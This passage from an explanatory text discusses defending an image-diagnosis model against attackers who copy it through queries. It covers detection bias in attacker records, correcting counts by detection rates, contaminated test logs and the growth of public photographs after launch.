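A company's record of past attackers is biased towards those it can detect. Suppose that, in the invented example, 80% of attackers send matching photographs and the company catches each kind of attacker at the same rate as its filter flags their queries. Of all attackers, 18.6% would be caught sending unrelated pictures and 5.6% sending matching ones. Attackers who send unrelated pictures would therefore make up 77% of the record, even though they are only 20% of all attackers. A company that relied on this record would conclude that the filter works against most attackers and install it.

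The company could correct its record by dividing each count by the corresponding detection rate. If it caught ten attackers with unrelated photographs and three with matching ones, it would estimate totals of $10/0.93\approx 11$ and $3/0.07\approx 43$, which gives the correct share of 80%. But if it caught only one with matching photographs, the estimated share would be 57%, and if it caught none, zero. The correction is unreliable with such small counts, and the company has to know how often it misses attackers. Public incident records also leave out attackers who weren't detected.

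Uncaught attackers also affect the two-sample test. If a share $c$ of the supposedly honest log consists of pictures like the substitute, the distance between the substitute and the log is $1-c$ times the distance between the substitute and honest traffic. With $c=10\%$, a true distance of 0.50 would be measured as 0.45, so the company would think attackers were slightly harder to recognise than they are. The effect on a detector can be much worse, as Liu and colleagues found when they mixed attack queries into their stock of honest ones.

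### Public data that grows after launch

A model may stay in service for years while hospitals and hobbyists keep publishing photographs. An attacker can wait to copy it, so the company should estimate what clients will have by the end of the model's service life. It can get a rough growth rate by sorting the teams' finds by publication date. If the teams could have collected 10,000 of the 30,000 photographs two years ago and 18,000 a year ago, the supply has grown by around 70% a year. This overstates the growth if many older photographs have since disappeared from the web.

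The service itself can add to the supply of labelled examples. When a client posts a photograph and the company's diagnosis on a health forum, anyone can use them as a labelled example without paying or being subject to a query limit. The company could include such posts in its yearly search, but it can't remove copies people have already saved.
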